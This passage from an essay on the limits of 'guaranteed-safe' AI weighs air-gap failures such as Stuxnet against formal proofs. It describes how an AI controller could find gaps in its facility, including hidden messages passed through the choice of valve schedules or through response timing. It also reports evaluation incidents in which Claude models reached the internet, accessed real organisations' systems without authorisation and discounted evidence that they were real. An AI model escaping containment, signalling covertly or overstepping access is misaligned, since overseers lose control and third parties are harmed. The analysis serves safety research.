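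The exclusions are openly stated, but they cover most of the ways attackers got in in the cases above: phishing in Ukraine, contractors for Stuxnet, and poor configuration at Petro Rabigh and the Polish heat plant. Verified software would have helped at later stages, since both Stuxnet and Triton exploited software flaws.

Natanz is a more direct answer to the objection, because it almost certainly had an air gap. Stuxnet probably came in with the engineers who programmed the controllers. One case can't establish how often a good air gap fails, especially when the attacker was a state with exceptional resources. But the weakness it exposed was the need for maintenance, which better physical barriers don't remove.

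A facility for an AI controller would need at least as many deliveries. Its software needs patches, its world model needs new measurements as equipment wears, and its developers will want to replace the AI with a better one. The facility must also send out results to be useful. Suppose 50 files, laptops or replacement parts enter in a year, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying something malicious past the checks. The chance of a breach is then about 0.5 per cent a year and almost 10 per cent over twenty years. To match a proof that limits the yearly risk to 10⁻⁶, the checks would have to miss fewer than one malicious item in 50 million deliveries, which no test could confirm, even for a fixed set of threats.

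An owner could seal the facility for three months at a time and do all maintenance between those periods. This would reduce the days on which anything could enter, and would suit the limited deployments that Dalrymple and colleagues propose. But anything that got in during maintenance could stay dormant and take effect after the facility was sealed again.

The objection also overlooks that the owners did not think their networks were badly isolated. Staff at Davis-Besse thought a firewall protected theirs, and the Polish grid operator had required a serial link to keep intruders at wind farms from reaching its computers. Anyone who claims that the next facility will be different needs evidence from people who have tried to break into it.

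The supporters are right, though, that most of the attacks did limited harm, so P(severe harm | not A) in the bound has so far been well below 1. That is partly because the attackers made mistakes or held back, and an owner can't count on the next attacker to do the same.

Isolation also made attacks much more expensive, as the spying and testing behind Stuxnet show. Fewer groups can afford to attack across an air gap, so closure lowers P(not A), though nobody can say by how much. That is a good reason to build closed facilities, but it doesn't justify setting P(not A) to zero.

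### What advocates and critics say about adversaries

Advocates of guaranteed-safe AI have considered attackers from the beginning. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) call for a "security mindset", in which designers make systems safe even against hostile AI. They expect every artificial general intelligence to hack as well as the best human hackers, and conclude that it will probably exploit any weakness that a proof has not ruled out.

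They propose extending the proofs to hardware. Provably compliant hardware would not run a program or fly a drone without a valid proof that doing so meets a formal specification. They want critical infrastructure to run on such hardware, and compare its guarantees to laws of physics that software can't break. As an example of current standards, they say the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was eight zeros for 15 years.

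Triton would certainly have been harder to load into hardware of this kind. But a proof, unlike a law of physics, applies only to a machine built and installed as the proof describes. A system can also meet its specification and still be open to attack. Tegmark and Omohundro write that it is quite easy to specify that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials. The attackers in Ukraine had valid credentials, so the companies' computers could have met that specification on the day of the blackout.

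Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, makes the most direct criticism of the physical premises. He asks how anyone could know that a physical machine matches the one described in the proof, with no hidden backdoors or manufacturing defects. He concludes that any guarantee about a physical system will need intensive and continuous inspection. His main example is the Perseverance Mars lander. Its engineers proved that its software was free of certain internal faults, but nobody proved that it would land. One analysis he cites attributes only about 20 per cent of the risk that a Mars mission fails to software.

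Most of Dickson's criticism concerns the complexity of biology and society, which is less of a problem for a closed plant. One reader replied that the essay attacks exaggerated versions of the proposals, for example by demanding a simulation of an entire human body when the advocates only want a DNA synthesiser to refuse certain pathogens. The complaint is fair, but the question about the machine in the room applies to simple plants as much as complicated ones. Inspection is also an awkward remedy for a closed facility because every inspector and test instrument has to cross the boundary, and Dickson notes that this access would raise new security concerns.

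Omohundro's replies narrow the original claim. In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, he says the goal is systems that adversaries "in a specified class" provably cannot break. Under Ammann's later essay, he adds that proofs about software are enough if the adversary can attack only through the designed digital channels. Ruling out physical attacks requires a model of the device itself and proofs that go beyond today's common practice. This is a much better statement of what a proof can offer, but someone has to choose the class, and the Polish grid operator's rule for wind farms left out the port that the attackers used.

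Ammann accepts that a guarantee applies to a model and that no model matches the world perfectly. To link the proof to the physical machine, Ammann proposes cryptography. A device can hold a secret key and use it to show that it is the device the proof describes and that nobody has changed it since. Ammann adds that this works only if people can trust that the hardware has not been tampered with, and the 2026 programme thesis still lists the problem as open.

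Dalrymple and colleagues suggest sensors that detect tampering and erase their own keys. These would be valuable, but a key identifies only the device, not its surroundings. If someone moves a pressure sensor to a different pipe without opening it, it will keep signing accurate readings of the wrong pipe's pressure. Tamper-resistant hardware can replace much of the inspection of chips, but people still have to inspect the pipes.

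The software engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the paper was drafted, rejects its core claims. Commenting on Ammann's essay, he writes that monitoring a system for anomalies is an excellent idea but would be pointless if there were a real guarantee. He overstates the conflict, because the proof limits P(harm | A) and monitoring can reveal signs that A is false, so a careful owner needs both. He has a stronger case against the name, since "guaranteed safe" suggests an unconditional claim about the plant, when the guarantee applies only if A holds.

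### An AI controller that looks for gaps

Unlike an ordinary control program, an AI controller might have a reason to explore its own facility. It would do so from inside the boundary, with access to the sensors and commands that an outside attacker needs months to reach.

An AI could choose an unsafe plan without hostile intentions. Suppose that the world model wrongly approves one plan in a million. A plan proposed at random has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrongly approved. If the AI instead searches through ten million plans for the one with the highest score, it will almost certainly find several that are wrongly approved. Whether it picks one depends on how they score, but a forbidden shortcut often scores well when the model leaves out the danger. Dalrymple and colleagues warn of a similar problem with specifications: a measure that tracks harm well in normal situations can stop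 doing so once an AI optimises for it. A more capable AI searches more plans, so P(not A) can rise even if nothing in the facility has changed.

Verification is a better answer to this than isolation alone. Earlier proposals for "boxing" an AI limited the channels through which it could act. Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish their approach from these by also requiring every output to pass the verifier. Similarly, one of ARIA's suggested projects would run each AI agent in a compartment with permission to use only certain files, tools and network addresses, on the assumption that an attacker may already have taken over the agent. The proof would cover anything the agent tries, like the stronger proof for the tank, and would build on the same idea as seL4.

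An AI might also send messages through outputs that the verifier approves. If a hundred valve schedules are equally safe, its choice among them can carry information to an accomplice or influence a person who reads it. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. A reader of the essay pointed out that the AI could also vary how long it takes to answer. If an observer can distinguish 1,000 different delays, each answer can carry about ten extra bits. The facility would have to release every answer at a fixed time, and its engineers would have to recognize timing and power consumption as possible channels before the AI used them.

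Proofs are weakest where the AI knows more about the physical machine than the people who modelled it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have already hacked formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of their hardware. Ammann therefore limits the approach to AI systems that are not capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles by calculation. The limit is sensible, but it adds another premise that developers would have to recheck for every new model.

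### Test environments that were open to the internet

AI developers already run simple closed facilities. They test how well a model can hack by putting it in a simulated network and asking it to break in. The test's safety depends on the network's boundary, because the model is supposed to attack whatever it can reach.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reported three incidents in which the boundary failed. Across the three incidents, Claude models reached the internet during tests that used an environment supplied by another company, and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic published a fuller account on 9 September, which also covered a fourth incident. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it. As is usual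 in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its released products.

The premise that the test environment was isolated was false when the tests began, so no attacker had to break it. The engineers relied on the isolation to make the tests safe and also told the models about it, which gave the models a reason to treat real computers as part of an exercise. According to the September account, the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. An AI that behaves acceptably only because it believes nothing outside is real will do more harm after a breach than one that checks. In the terms of the bound, the false premise made A untrue and also raised P(harm | not A).

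Two other incidents were reported the same summer. Anthropic noted in its July report that OpenAI had disclosed a case in which several models broke out of an isolated test environment. The UK AI Security Institute reported the other incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so this incident is evidence about its behaviour and not about isolation.

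The failures were also hard to find afterwards. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic first used AI agents to search 141,000 test transcripts and missed the fourth incident. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others. Anthropic has given METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to the transcripts and to Anthropic employees so that METR can conduct its own investigation.

A misconfigured connection is one of the easier gaps to detect in advance. Before each test, a simple program inside the environment can try to reach an outside address, and operators can call off the test if the program succeeds. The check should run again during the test, because someone may change a setting. This check would not detect a route that opens only when a capable model exploits an unknown flaw, which is the kind of gap a closed facility for advanced AI would most need to rule out.
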